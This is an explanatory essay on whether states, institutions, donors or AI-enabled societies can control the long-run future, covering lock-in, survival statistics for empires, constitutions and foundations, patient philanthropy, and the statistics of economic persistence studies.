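# Can anyone control the long-run future, and should anyone try?

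## What would count as controlling the long-run future?

The long-run future is whatever happens centuries, millennia or millions of years from now. People have often tried to settle some part of it in advance. Founders write constitutions, churches fix creeds, and donors endow foundations that they mean to last forever. In 1787 John Adams wrote that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", a passage that Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls prophetic. Whether a state, firm, religion or movement can steer events over such spans is a factual question about history, competition and foresight. It now also involves artificial intelligence, because some researchers think advanced AI would make lasting control possible for the first time. The moral question of whether anyone should try needs separate arguments.

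### Influence without control

In 1492 Christopher Columbus sailed west from Spain to find a sea route to Asia. He landed in the Caribbean instead, and the European conquest and settlement that followed have shaped the world for more than five hundred years. He never found his route, and he can hardly have had modern Brazil or the United States in mind. Columbus influenced the long-run future, since he made it different from what it would otherwise have been, but he didn't control it. Controlling the future means making it match one's aims and keeping it that way despite disturbances.

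The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) distinguishes causation from control by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. An archer causes an arrow's flight but cannot correct for a gust of wind after releasing it, while someone flying a model aeroplane by radio can correct for the gust. Anyone who wants to control events after their death is in the archer's position unless they leave behind something that can make corrections, such as a loyal successor, a church, a court, or perhaps a machine.

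Getting the intended result doesn't prove control either. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd imagines a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits exactly the home run he intended, though he might have missed a pitch an inch higher. Shepherd therefore measures the control an agent possesses by how often the result comes close enough to the plan when the intention stays fixed and the circumstances vary over many trials. A darts player who hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 such trials has control to degree 0.11. If his dart lands within an inch of it 46 times, he has control to degree 0.46 by that looser standard.

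Each historical actor gets only one try. A lawgiver whose laws survive for six centuries may have been skilled or, like Frankie, lucky, and with enough lawgivers in the record, a few are bound to succeed by luck. The test is whether the laws would also have survived a weaker heir, a run of bad harvests, or an invasion that happened not to come. Shepherd's measure also allows for partial control. A prophet, for example, might have a good deal of control over whether a religion survives and almost none over what its followers believe in a thousand years.

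### What an actor would need

A high success rate over long spans takes foresight, settled aims, enough power or coordination, and persistence.

Foresight, which Columbus lacked, is knowing where one's acts will lead well enough to choose between them. Without it, an actor can change a great deal and get nothing he wanted. Assadi writes mostly about coordination, but he concedes in a note that choosing the future would also require much knowledge of long-run consequences, and he calls it "very much open to doubt" whether humanity can get that knowledge.

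Settled aims are goals that stay the same for as long as the plan runs. The threat to them is value drift, a change over time in what the people or systems holding power want. A dynasty can keep its throne for three hundred years and still abandon its founder's project, because each heir wants something different from the last. Aims can also lack the detail needed to follow them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) observes that the people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, yet nobody can now work out what they would have thought about moral dilemmas that new technology raises. They didn't record enough of their views, so even a perfectly obedient follower would have to guess.

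Power or coordination is the ability to act on an aim when others are pursuing different ones. The spread of farming shows what happens without it. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers came to outnumber foragers and, on Assadi's account, tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change. No Stone Age band could have stopped it, even if its members had foreseen it, because that would have required worldwide agreement.

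The singleton is at the far end of this scale. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but the definition does not require foresight or stable aims.

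Persistence is how long an effect lasts after its cause has gone. Without enough of it, an act's effects wash out, fading until they make no predictable difference. Hitler wanted a Thousand-Year Reich, but as Finnveden and colleagues recall, it lasted twelve years, until Germany lost the war. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives some general reasons why past actors could do so little: they die, they cannot precisely determine what the next generation will value, and they cannot set up institutions that reliably represent their goals afterwards. A founder who can't bind the heirs loses both settled aims and persistence, so in practice the requirements overlap. But an effect can also outlast the aims behind it. The pyramids at Giza have stood for some 4,500 years, though nobody now serves the aims of the kings who built them.

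### Who made the difference?

Columbus's influence may be smaller than it looks. Pedro Álvares Cabral reached Brazil in 1500 on his way to India, so Europeans would very likely have found the Americas within a few years even if Columbus had never sailed. Their arrival had low contingency, meaning that slightly different events could not easily have prevented it.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put numbers on this idea. Take some feature of the world and some event that affects how long the feature lasts. Persistence is then the feature's total duration, given the event. Contingency is the share of that duration which the event added. Significance is the average value per unit of time over the added stretch. The three multiply together:

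change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods, and an event makes it present in all four instead of only the middle two. Persistence is 4, and contingency is 1/2, since the event accounts for half of the duration. The added periods are worth 1 and 8, so significance is their average, 4.5, and the product is 4.5 × 4 × 1/2 = 9. Adding 1 and 8 directly gives the same answer, but people can often make a rough guess at each factor when they have no idea of the total. MacAskill and colleagues offer this method as a heuristic, and it works most naturally when the event's main effect is to make something last longer.

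A feature can be highly persistent but barely contingent. An early farmer might have wanted the whole world to farm, and that wish came true and has stayed true for thousands of years. But if competition drove the change, it would have happened without that farmer, who therefore didn't control it. An actor controls an outcome only if it matches the actor's aim and does so partly because of the actor.

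Path-dependence means that later outcomes depend on which of several possible earlier events occurred. A contingent event, one that could easily have gone the other way, need not have lasting effects. If a coin toss decides who speaks first at a meeting, nothing depends on the result a year later. If the toss decided which of two rival heirs took a throne, a great deal might still depend on it.

### Lock-in, and rulers who could change course but don't

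Path-dependence at its strongest goes by the name of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. The definition by Finnveden and colleagues has two parts. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, with a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities.

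The uncertainty here is that of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random, rather than that of an ordinary person living through the event. Global value lock-in is a special case. Before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values. After it, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and very probably none will ever leave that set.

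Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition. Independent groups setting off into space in different directions would also be one, if that made global coordination permanently impossible. Either could happen without anyone intending it, so lock-in doesn't require anyone to be in control.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires specifying for whom change is impossible, which is unclear if the beings in charge were built to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its first guess about how to live from one that remains willing to change its mind but is unlikely to because it has reflected for so long.

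MacAskill calls that definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". To most people, "lock-in" suggests a situation that no one can change. In some of the cases that worry him most, though, the people in power keep shaping society in the same way indefinitely even though they are free to change course. The Forethought essay also notes that there is no sharp threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction, so there is no clear boundary between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence. For MacAskill, a persistently path-dependent effect must be one that could easily have failed to occur, that in expectation lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole life, and that predictably changes how good or bad one should expect the future to be.

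That last condition refers to value, which Finnveden and colleagues leave out of their definition of lock-in. Neither definition requires that anyone intended the effect. Both therefore describe very durable influence, and an argument that lock-in is coming does not by itself show that anyone will get what they want.

Both works rely heavily on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work as well as people or more cheaply. Their definitions differ slightly, since Finnveden and colleagues require AGI to do all tasks and Assadi requires it to do almost all human labour. Their reasons for thinking that AGI could hold a society's values need a separate discussion.

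### Centuries, millennia and the lifetime of civilisation

"Long-run" can refer to such different timespans that evidence about one may be useless for another. If an institution has a 90% chance of surviving any given century, which would be excellent, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 35%. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need to reduce its risk of ending to about one in 14,000 per century.

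The case that people can deliberately influence the future over centuries is fairly good. Assadi doubts that humanity will choose its future, but grants that choice has shaped events "at least on the scale of centuries", citing certain political constitutions and many features of the world religions.

It is less clear how much cultural differences persist over millennia. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel accepts that some do. For example, Europe has been mostly Christian, and the Middle East mostly Muslim, for more than a thousand years. But he thinks technology and economics matter more over longer periods. He offers the informed but intuitive guess that, without technological or economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it actually did.

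Civilisation could last millions of years on Earth, or trillions in space, and there is no direct historical evidence about such timescales. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because in their view a society that accepted complete stagnation could avoid most sources of drift. To last longer, it would have to leave the planet, and it might meet aliens or physical events that nobody has yet observed. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, though they regard only a 20% probability as fairly robust. They are estimating whether such stability is feasible, not whether anyone will achieve it.

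A constitution's survival for two centuries is little evidence that it could last for twenty. Nor does the constant upheaval of the past prove that upheaval will go on for ever. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in some slot. Sceptics doubt that history has any lasting state to settle into.

### Worse, or less free?

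People who worry about AI often say that humanity might "lose control of its future". Garfinkel objects that humanity has never had this control. No one decided that farming would displace foraging, that complex states would arise or that slavery would become common. As long as strong competition or substantial random drift continues, he argues, no generation really gets to choose the future, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence on it.

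He therefore separates the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether we will have less freedom to choose it. He thinks an AI revolution could turn out much worse by present values than farming did by the values of foragers, even if people today have at least as much say over the result as the foragers had. A dictator with complete control of the world could also make it dreadful, while an unplanned future could turn out well.

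Control over history also differs from control over one's own life. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep human beings in a simulated world. Garfinkel remarks that these people may have about as much influence over the distant future as foragers had twenty thousand years ago, but far less control over their own lives. Someone can therefore object to their condition without believing that humanity ever controlled the course of history.

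How much freedom anyone has to choose the long-run future is a factual question, and people can gather evidence on it before they agree on what a good future would be. The value of that freedom depends on who would use it. Garfinkel notes that if humanity has a rare chance to take control and misses it, that is bad only if the generation with the chance would have chosen something better than what would have happened otherwise.

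## How long do states, constitutions, firms and foundations last?

For most of history, founders who wanted their plans to continue after their death have relied on institutions. Researchers have used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that insurers apply to human lives, to measure how long several kinds of institution last.

Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something still in existence ends. The rate applies only to those that have survived so far, so it is very high for people aged 105, even though few people die at that age because few reach it.

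The simplest case is a hazard that stays the same at every age. If the hazard is h, the share of an original group that survives for t years is

share surviving = e^(−h × t)

and the mean lifetime is 1/h. The half-life, by which time half of the group has gone, is about 0.69 times the mean. Suppose it is ten years. The group then halves ten times in a century, and 1/2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024, so about one member in a thousand is left. A mean life of 220 years sounds far safer, and over a century it is. But over a millennium the share surviving is e^(−1000/220), or about one in a hundred.

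A constant hazard also means that the risk of collapse doesn't change with age. An empire that has lasted 300 years is as likely to fall next year as one founded last year.

### Empires and premodern states

Arbesman (2011) found this pattern in the lifetimes of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. An exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years fitted the lifetimes well, as expected if the risk of collapse does not change with an empire's age. Two more flexible curves fitted better still, but Arbesman kept the exponential because it has only one parameter and no tested theory of imperial collapse favoured another curve. With only 41 cases, it is hard to tell such curves apart.

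Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) repeated the exercise on 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210. The exponential curve fitted again, and a standard test found no significant departure from it, though Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the curve is right. The curve predicts that about one empire in 29, or five or six of the 168, should last a thousand years. At least five did, among them Venice and Rome with its Byzantine continuation. The fit is worse for the longest-lived empires. Two of the five, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India, lasted around 2,000 years, but the expected number lasting that long is only about 0.2.

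Marten Scheffer and colleagues disagree about the younger states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They analysed 324 premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose for roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of death, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), which is why nobody lives to 200. A state's risk stays high after its second century but stops rising, so a few states last for millennia. Luke Kemp, who worked on the study, reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern also appeared in a separate database of 291 polities and remained when the team left out dynasties.

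Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide what counts as one state. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but every Chinese dynasty as a new one. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) dates the 324 states by common expert opinion and counts anything from a complete social collapse to a coup as an "end", which can include Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp also left out some 30 polities, including Elam and Venice, because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. Leaving out such long-lived cases makes older states look slightly more likely to end than they were, but it could hardly produce a rise in risk over the first two hundred years.

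In all three studies, lasting five centuries did not make a state less likely to end. Their disagreement therefore matters less than it seems for a founder with very long plans.

### Constitutions

National constitutions are much shorter-lived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to record every constitution that an independent state had adopted since 1789, and found 792. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. They count a constitution as ended when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they conclude that only half last more than nineteen years. If a constitution's risk of ending were the same every year, only about one in 5,700 would last as long as that of the United States has.

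A constitution's risk of death doesn't seem to be constant, however. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that the risk peaks at age fifteen, at about 27 deaths a year per 1,000 constitutions, and declines to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. Norwegian marriages follow a similar course, with the peak at six years. These rates aren't quite consistent with a median lifespan of nineteen years, since half of all constitutions would reach twenty-five even at a steady 27 deaths per 1,000. The shape of the curve is probably more reliable than its height. In any case, the benefit of age is modest. At 20 deaths per 1,000, a fifty-year-old constitution has an even chance of surviving another 34 years.

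Founders can somewhat improve a constitution's odds of lasting. Elkins and colleagues find that wars and other crises raise the risk that it will end, while a flexible amendment procedure and a legitimate adoption process lower that risk. They estimate that these choices can add decades to a constitution's life.

### Listed companies

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed 26,561 companies that reported sales in North American stock-market records between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales there and as dead when it stopped.

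Thousands of the companies were still alive in 2009, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out gives a half-life of about seven years, which is too short because it excludes the companies that survived. The researchers therefore used methods that count a surviving company as having lived at least as long as it had been observed to live. These gave a half-life of between 10.5 and 12 years, depending on the method, and the researchers call ten years typical. The risk of dying was somewhat lower at first, then stayed about the same as companies aged, and it varied little between industries.

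The deaths counted here include mergers and acquisitions, which made up 45% of the total. Bankruptcy and liquidation together made up only 8%. An acquired company may keep its staff, its products and even its name, but its founder loses any assurance about who will run it.

### The very old

Some institutions have lasted far longer than these averages. The Catholic Church is nearly two thousand years old. The University of Bologna dates itself to 1088, and teaching at Oxford began by 1096. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese building firm, traced its origins to AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

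Lists of cases like these suffer from a selection effect, because hardly anyone remembers the institutions that failed in their fortieth year. The oracle at Delphi had an endowment, and donors in ancient Egypt, Greece and Rome set up trusts meant to be perpetual. All of them are defunct, as Heather Higgins points out in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*. We can't estimate a founder's odds from the survival of the Church without knowing how many other religious bodies began with similar hopes, and no one has that number.

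Still, a single constant hazard can't be right for every firm, because several firms in Japan and Europe have survived for hundreds of years. Daepp and colleagues raise this difficulty about their own result. They calculate that if the world has 100 million companies and the hazard is 0.1 a year, slightly higher than a ten-year half-life implies, about 4,500 companies should reach the age of 100 and none should reach 200. With a ten-year half-life, about a hundred should reach 200, but none should reach 500.

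One explanation is that institutions differ from the start. If 900 out of 1,000 institutions are fragile, with a hazard of 2% a year, and the other 100 are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.1%, then about 16 fragile ones and 82 sturdy ones remain after 200 years. The group's average hazard has dropped from 1.8% a year to 0.4%, although no single institution has become safer. After 1,000 years, 37 are left. If all 1,000 had kept the original average hazard of 1.8%, the chance of even one lasting that long would have been about one in 70,000.

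So a hazard that falls with age makes very long lives much more likely. It also means that an institution that has lasted 500 years is probably one of the sturdy ones. This helps someone choosing an old institution to entrust with a plan, but someone starting a new one doesn't know whether it is sturdy.

Whether anything could last forever depends on how fast the hazard falls. Suppose it is 1% a year in the first century and halves every century after that. The hazards then add up to 2 over all time, and e^(−2) is 0.135, so more than one institution in eight would never end. If the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to age, the total grows without limit and everything ends eventually. Nothing in the historical data comes close to the faster decline. The hazard for constitutions, for example, is only about a quarter below its peak by age fifty.

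### Survival of the body and survival of the purpose

All these figures count bodies: a state, a document, a company that files accounts. A founder usually cares about what the body is for.

Henry VI and Archbishop Chichele founded All Souls College, Oxford, in 1438 so that its fellows would pray for the dead, especially the English killed in the wars in France. The college has lasted almost six centuries, but England abandoned that kind of prayer at the Reformation, and All Souls is now a wealthy centre of academic research. Constitutions can also outlast their purposes, or be replaced while those purposes persist. Elkins and colleagues give the example of Chile, where Augusto Pinochet commissioned the 1980 constitution to make his authoritarian system permanent. It was much amended but stayed in force after the country became a democracy. They also count 29 constitutions in the Dominican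 Republic since 1844, under rule that remained authoritarian more or less throughout.

Higgins gives several reasons why charitable foundations drift away from their donors' intentions. Donors often write down too little about what they want. Over time, people who never knew the donor replace those who did, and professional staff replace the family. Hardly anyone outside the foundation can hold the people running it to account. Even a clear instruction leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Higgins suggests that a donor who left money to help poor inner-city schoolchildren might have favoured handing out condoms, while later trustees could pay for abstinence lessons and still comply with the donor's wording.

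Her examples also include trusts that went wrong because they followed the donor's instructions. In Victorian England, trustees had to give green clothes to the poor because a donor named Greene had required it. Another donor set up a fund in 1849 to help westward-bound settlers who stopped in St Louis. By 1900 it no longer served any useful purpose, but changing its terms took seven court cases and more than thirty years. A donor planning for the next five hundred years has no obviously safe way to write the deed, because loose instructions make it easier for trustees to drift from the donor's aims, while tight ones can become absurd. Higgins is arguing for limits on the lifespan of foundations and picks cases that support them, but donors face this problem whether or not limits are the right remedy.

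The closest thing to a count of how often foundations drift from their donors' intentions is Martin Morse Wooster's *How Great Philanthropists Failed and You Can Succeed at Protecting Your Legacy*, which examines fourteen philanthropic trusts. According to a review in Philanthropy Daily, Wooster finds that nine violate their donors' intentions, including the Ford, MacArthur and Pew foundations, and that five keep to them. Nine out of fourteen is not an estimate of how common drift is, because Wooster chose the cases. The reviewer also complains that none of the detailed success stories is about a liberal foundation that stayed liberal, so the division between faithful and drifting foundations is suspiciously similar to the division between right and left. The five successes are also young, and the oldest of them, the Duke Endowment and the JM Foundation, date from 1924.

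The same review mentions the Rhodes Trust, which now uses Cecil Rhodes's fortune to send black South Africans to Oxford. Rhodes wanted to extend "British rule throughout the world". Most people would call the change an improvement, but it also shows that he failed to control how his money would be used.

Drift from the founder's purpose can be treated as a second hazard, with its annual rate added to the rate at which institutions end. If an institution has a mean life of 220 years and is as likely to abandon its purpose in any year as it is to end, it has about a one in a hundred chance of still existing after a thousand years, and about a one in 9,000 chance of both existing and still doing what its founder wanted.

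### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia with a plan for the next two centuries. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. He expected each fund to hold £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which the city and its state would divide a little over £4 million.

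Franklin's sums were correct, since £1,000 at 5% becomes about £131,000 in a hundred years. But fewer and fewer young men qualified for the loans, Philanthropy Roundtable recounts, so the funds never came near the size he had expected, and by the time the first payment was due the cities had already completed the grand projects he had in mind. Boston used part of its money to help establish a trade school, and Philadelphia's went to the Franklin Institute, a scientific body. For most of the fifty years before 1990, the Philadelphia fund lent money for mortgages.

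When the two hundred years were up, Boston had almost $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Philadelphia decided to spend its share on scholarships for local high-school students, and Boston's eventually went to the trade school.

That is a good result for an attempt to control the long-run future. Franklin was fairly successful at making the funds last, and much of the money ended up helping young people learn a trade, which he would surely have liked. But he had poor control over the size of the funds, and the lending scheme, which he had specified most closely, gave way to other uses. He had left the final use open, and people alive in the 1990s chose it.

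### Money left to grow

The economist Robin Hanson has used Franklin's bequests to argue for what people now call patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money today to give it away much later. Investment returns have usually exceeded the rate of economic growth, so a donor who waits should be able to do more good than one who gives at once. At 2% a year after inflation, a sum grows about fifty-fold in two centuries and about 400 million-fold in a thousand years.

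Most such funds would be lost along the way. If the risk of losing everything is 0.5% a year, a fund has less than a 1% chance of lasting the millennium. But the gain if it survives is so large that the *expected* sum is still more than two million times the original. As long as the annual return exceeds the annual risk of loss, the expected value keeps rising even as the fund becomes more likely to have disappeared. Hanson's case can therefore be sound as a gamble even though any particular donor would have almost no control.

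The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the historical record is too bad to justify relying on perpetual endowments. He argues that founders of monasteries, temples and waqfs (the charitable endowments of Islamic law) almost always meant them to be permanent, and that the law went to great lengths to make waqfs irrevocable, but rulers expropriated these institutions or they failed anyway. Endowments can also do badly without being seized. Trustees managed the estate of Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber magnate, for almost a century, in a country that was growing richer at an extraordinary rate and saw no great confiscation. On Branwen's figures, the estate shrank in real terms from about $400 million to about $100 million.

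Philip Trammell, an economist who has done much of the theoretical work on patient philanthropy, replies that the closures were not independent. One conquest can wipe out every endowment in a region. If the chance of such a conquest is 0.5% a year, an endowment has a 0.7% chance of surviving a thousand years. But a historian who found no survivors among a billion small endowments might conclude that the odds were below one in a billion. Branwen answers that bodies with separate managers and separate tasks still failed.

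Trammell is right about the statistics, since a thousand closures in one conquest are closer to one observation than to a thousand. But this is limited comfort to a donor, whose fund would be caught in the same conquest unless the money was spread over several countries. The simple arithmetic also leaves out the fund's size. A fund that began with a billionth of the world's wealth and outgrew the economy by 1% a year would own everything in about 2,100 years. Some government would presumably step in long before then, so the hazard can hardly stay constant while the fund grows.

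Founders Pledge (2020), an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, drew on Trammell's research to propose a fund that would run "potentially over centuries or millennia". It opened a Patient Philanthropy Fund the following year. Under the proposal, the money stays invested unless there is a strong case that a grant would do more good than waiting. A sharp rise in the estimated risk of expropriation, for example, could justify trying to spend the money before anyone could take it. Founders Pledge thought it more than 50% likely that a well-governed fund of this kind would be among the best options it knew for benefiting the long-term future, if the legal obstacles could be overcome, but stressed that it did not hold its views strongly.

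The proposal handles drift by fixing very little. Its suggested legal objective was to provide "maximum benefit to all sentient beings, regardless of where or when they exist", and didn't mention investing or any particular cause. That wording can't go out of date as the St Louis travellers' fund did, but it rules out so little that two boards with opposite programmes could both claim to be following it. Founders Pledge wanted carefully chosen trustees and a solid succession process to guard the objective. The plan therefore depends on each board, for centuries, handing over to successors who interpret the objective the same way, and Higgins expects foundations to fail at the handover between generations.

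## How much do events of centuries ago still shape the present?

The kingdoms and traders that ran Africa's slave trades disappeared long ago, yet some economists think the trades still affect how far people in Africa trust their neighbours. Such an effect doesn't depend on any institution surviving, so it is possible even though states and foundations are unlikely to last. Since about 2000, economists have claimed to find such effects in dozens of papers, which they call persistence studies.

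### From a past event to a present outcome

A persistence study starts with something that varied from place to place in the past, such as the number of people slave traders took from each area. Researchers call this the exposure. They then choose an outcome they can measure today, such as trust, and use regression to estimate how much it changes, on average, as the exposure rises while other measured factors stay the same. Because exposures and outcomes come in many different units, researchers often express both in standard deviations, a measure of how far places typically are from the average. An effect of 0.2 then means that places one standard deviation higher in exposure are, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher in the outcome.

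A correlation of this kind may have a common cause, such as a good harbour that attracted both medieval merchants and modern industry. In *Persistence*, a critical review of seven well-known papers, Sevilla therefore recommends looking for a natural experiment. The researcher finds an instrument, something that influenced the exposure but could have affected the outcome only through that exposure, and then uses only the part of the exposure that the instrument predicts.

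A real effect of past events may have persisted through families or through the place itself, with its laws, roads and schools. To separate these two routes, researchers compare children of immigrants who live in the same country but whose parents came from different ones. If the children differ according to their parents' origins, the parents must have passed something on, though it could be genetic as well as cultural.

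### Slave raids and mistrust

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) compared slave exports between 1400 and 1900 with surveys from 2005. The surveys asked people how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council, and members of their own and other ethnic groups. *Persistence* (Voth, 2020) explains that most slave catchers were themselves African. Being wary even of neighbours and kin could therefore keep a family safe, and parents had good reason to teach their children the same.

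When Sevilla reran the analysis, one standard deviation more slave exports from a person's ancestral group was associated with 0.19 standard deviations less trust. To estimate the causal effect on trust in neighbours, he used the distance from the group's historical home to the coast as an instrument. Across nearly 16,000 respondents from 251 ethnic groups, the estimated effect was 0.10, with a standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) of 0.03.

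Distance from the coast could affect trust in other ways, such as through trade and wealth. Nunn and Wantchekon reply that outside Africa, distance from the coast is not correlated with trust. Sevilla finds this result hard to ignore, but surprising enough to be worth rechecking.

About 43% of the respondents had left their ancestral homeland, which let Nunn and Wantchekon separate the effect of their ancestors' history from the effect of the history of the place where they now lived. Ancestry mattered about three times as much as place. This suggests that families carried most of the effect with them, but it doesn't show that the raids taught anyone mistrust. The raiders may instead have caught the more trusting people and left the wary ones to have children.

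The result also depends heavily on one part of the continent. When Sevilla removed respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, about a quarter of the sample, the estimate fell to 0.03 with a standard error of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. He still leans towards believing in the effect because these countries supply so much of the data. But they are close together, and something else about that region could explain the result.

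### The plough and women's work

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn tested an idea from the economist Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, which gave men an advantage in the fields. Boserup argued that this also gave them more power at home, and that beliefs about what women should do persisted after people left farming. The three economists compared traditional plough use with five modern outcomes, including women's participation in the labour force in 2000. Their instrument was the suitability of the land for different crops, since some crops are better suited to ploughing.

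In Sevilla's rerun across countries, plough use one standard deviation higher was associated with female labour force participation 0.32 standard deviations lower. The natural experiment gave a very large effect of 0.78, but with a standard error of 0.37. Testing several outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. The usual test passes one false result in twenty, so if five independent outcomes were all unrelated to the plough, at least one would still pass 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5). After Sevilla corrected for this, a result as strong as the one for women's work had a 16% probability of arising by chance.

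The evidence from families is weaker still. Among nearly 80,000 women in the United States whose mothers came from 126 countries, Sevilla found an effect of only 0.01. Adjusting for income raises it to 0.03, which is barely statistically significant, and no longer significant once he corrects for the number of outcomes. He distrusts the adjustment anyway, because income may partly depend on whether women work, and controlling for a consequence of the outcome can create a false link. If the plough did reduce women's employment, it probably did so mainly through something that families don't take abroad.

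Voth would have liked to see evidence from the years in between. If countries with heavy plough use didn't have especially unequal gender roles in 1900, and the correlation appeared only after 1950, persistence would be a poor explanation for it.

### How random maps can explain the present

Both studies compare places on a map, and Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argues that such comparisons can easily produce strong statistical results even when the things compared are unrelated. On a map of average incomes where height stands for wealth, rich towns mostly have rich neighbours, so the map has broad hills and valleys rather than isolated spikes. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, will also have broad hills and valleys. With only a few hills on each map, some will often coincide by chance, or the hills on one map will fall in the valleys of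 the other. An ordinary regression treats every town as a separate piece of evidence, so a single chance overlap between two hills can look like fifty independent matches.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) includes a simulation of 250 towns in which neighbouring towns resembled each other. This resemblance made the variance of the towns' average about twenty times what it would be if the towns were independent, so the 250 towns estimated the average about as precisely as a dozen independent towns would.

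Researchers usually judge an effect by its t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Values beyond 2 in either direction should turn up by chance about one time in twenty. Kelly generated pairs of unrelated random maps, measured both at the same 200 sites, and regressed one on the other. When the resemblance between sites faded out over three-tenths of the map's width, nearly half of the pairs gave a t-statistic above 2, and a quarter gave one above 3. The cutoff had to be raised to 5.5 before only about one pair in twenty exceeded it.

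He then took a leading regression from each of 27 persistence papers in top economics journals. He replaced the historical exposure with random maps and checked how often they predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did. He also replaced the modern outcome with random maps and checked how often the real history seemed to explain them. Only about a quarter of the results were robust.

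In the middle range of his simulations, random maps predicted trust better than the slave trade did 7% of the time, and predicted women's work better than historical plough use did 10% of the time. These aren't terrible scores, but plough use was also a significant predictor of made-up outcomes in 53% of simulations, when it should have been significant in only 5%.

### Voth's defence and a stricter test

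Voth, who co-wrote two of the 27 papers, accepts that the field has problems. With 50 historical variables and 50 modern outcomes, researchers could run 2,500 regressions, and about 125 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. He also points out that nobody had published a paper linking witch-hunts to the position of women today, though the reasoning would be as good as for many published links. Researchers may have looked for this link and found nothing.

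Voth, however, thinks Kelly's criticism is mostly wrong. Kelly tested the first regression in each paper, which typically has few controls, while later regressions often compare places within the same district or province. When Voth reran the test on a paper linking Protestantism to literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia, random maps beat Protestantism 56% of the time in the simple regression but only 1% with the full controls. He also complains that Kelly chose unfavourable outcomes. Voth's own paper with Nico Voigtländer links German pogroms of 1348–50 to five measures of antisemitism between the world wars. Kelly tested only one, the Nazi vote in 1928, and Voth reports stronger results for the other four.

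Conley and Kelly addressed the objection about controls by using regressions from 30 studies with the full set of controls included. For their placebo test, they replaced the exposure with random maps in which neighbours resemble each other about as much as they do in the real data. These maps can't have caused anything, so the real exposure should predict the outcome better than nearly all of them if it had an effect. The test also checks the original standard errors. If they are right, about 5% of the random maps should appear significant, but in the median study 27% did.

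The synthetic-outcome test keeps the real historical exposure but replaces the modern outcome with invented data, which combine a broad geographical trend with random noise that is similar in neighbouring places. If the exposure often predicts the invented outcomes as well as it predicts the real one, the original result is weak evidence of a historical effect.

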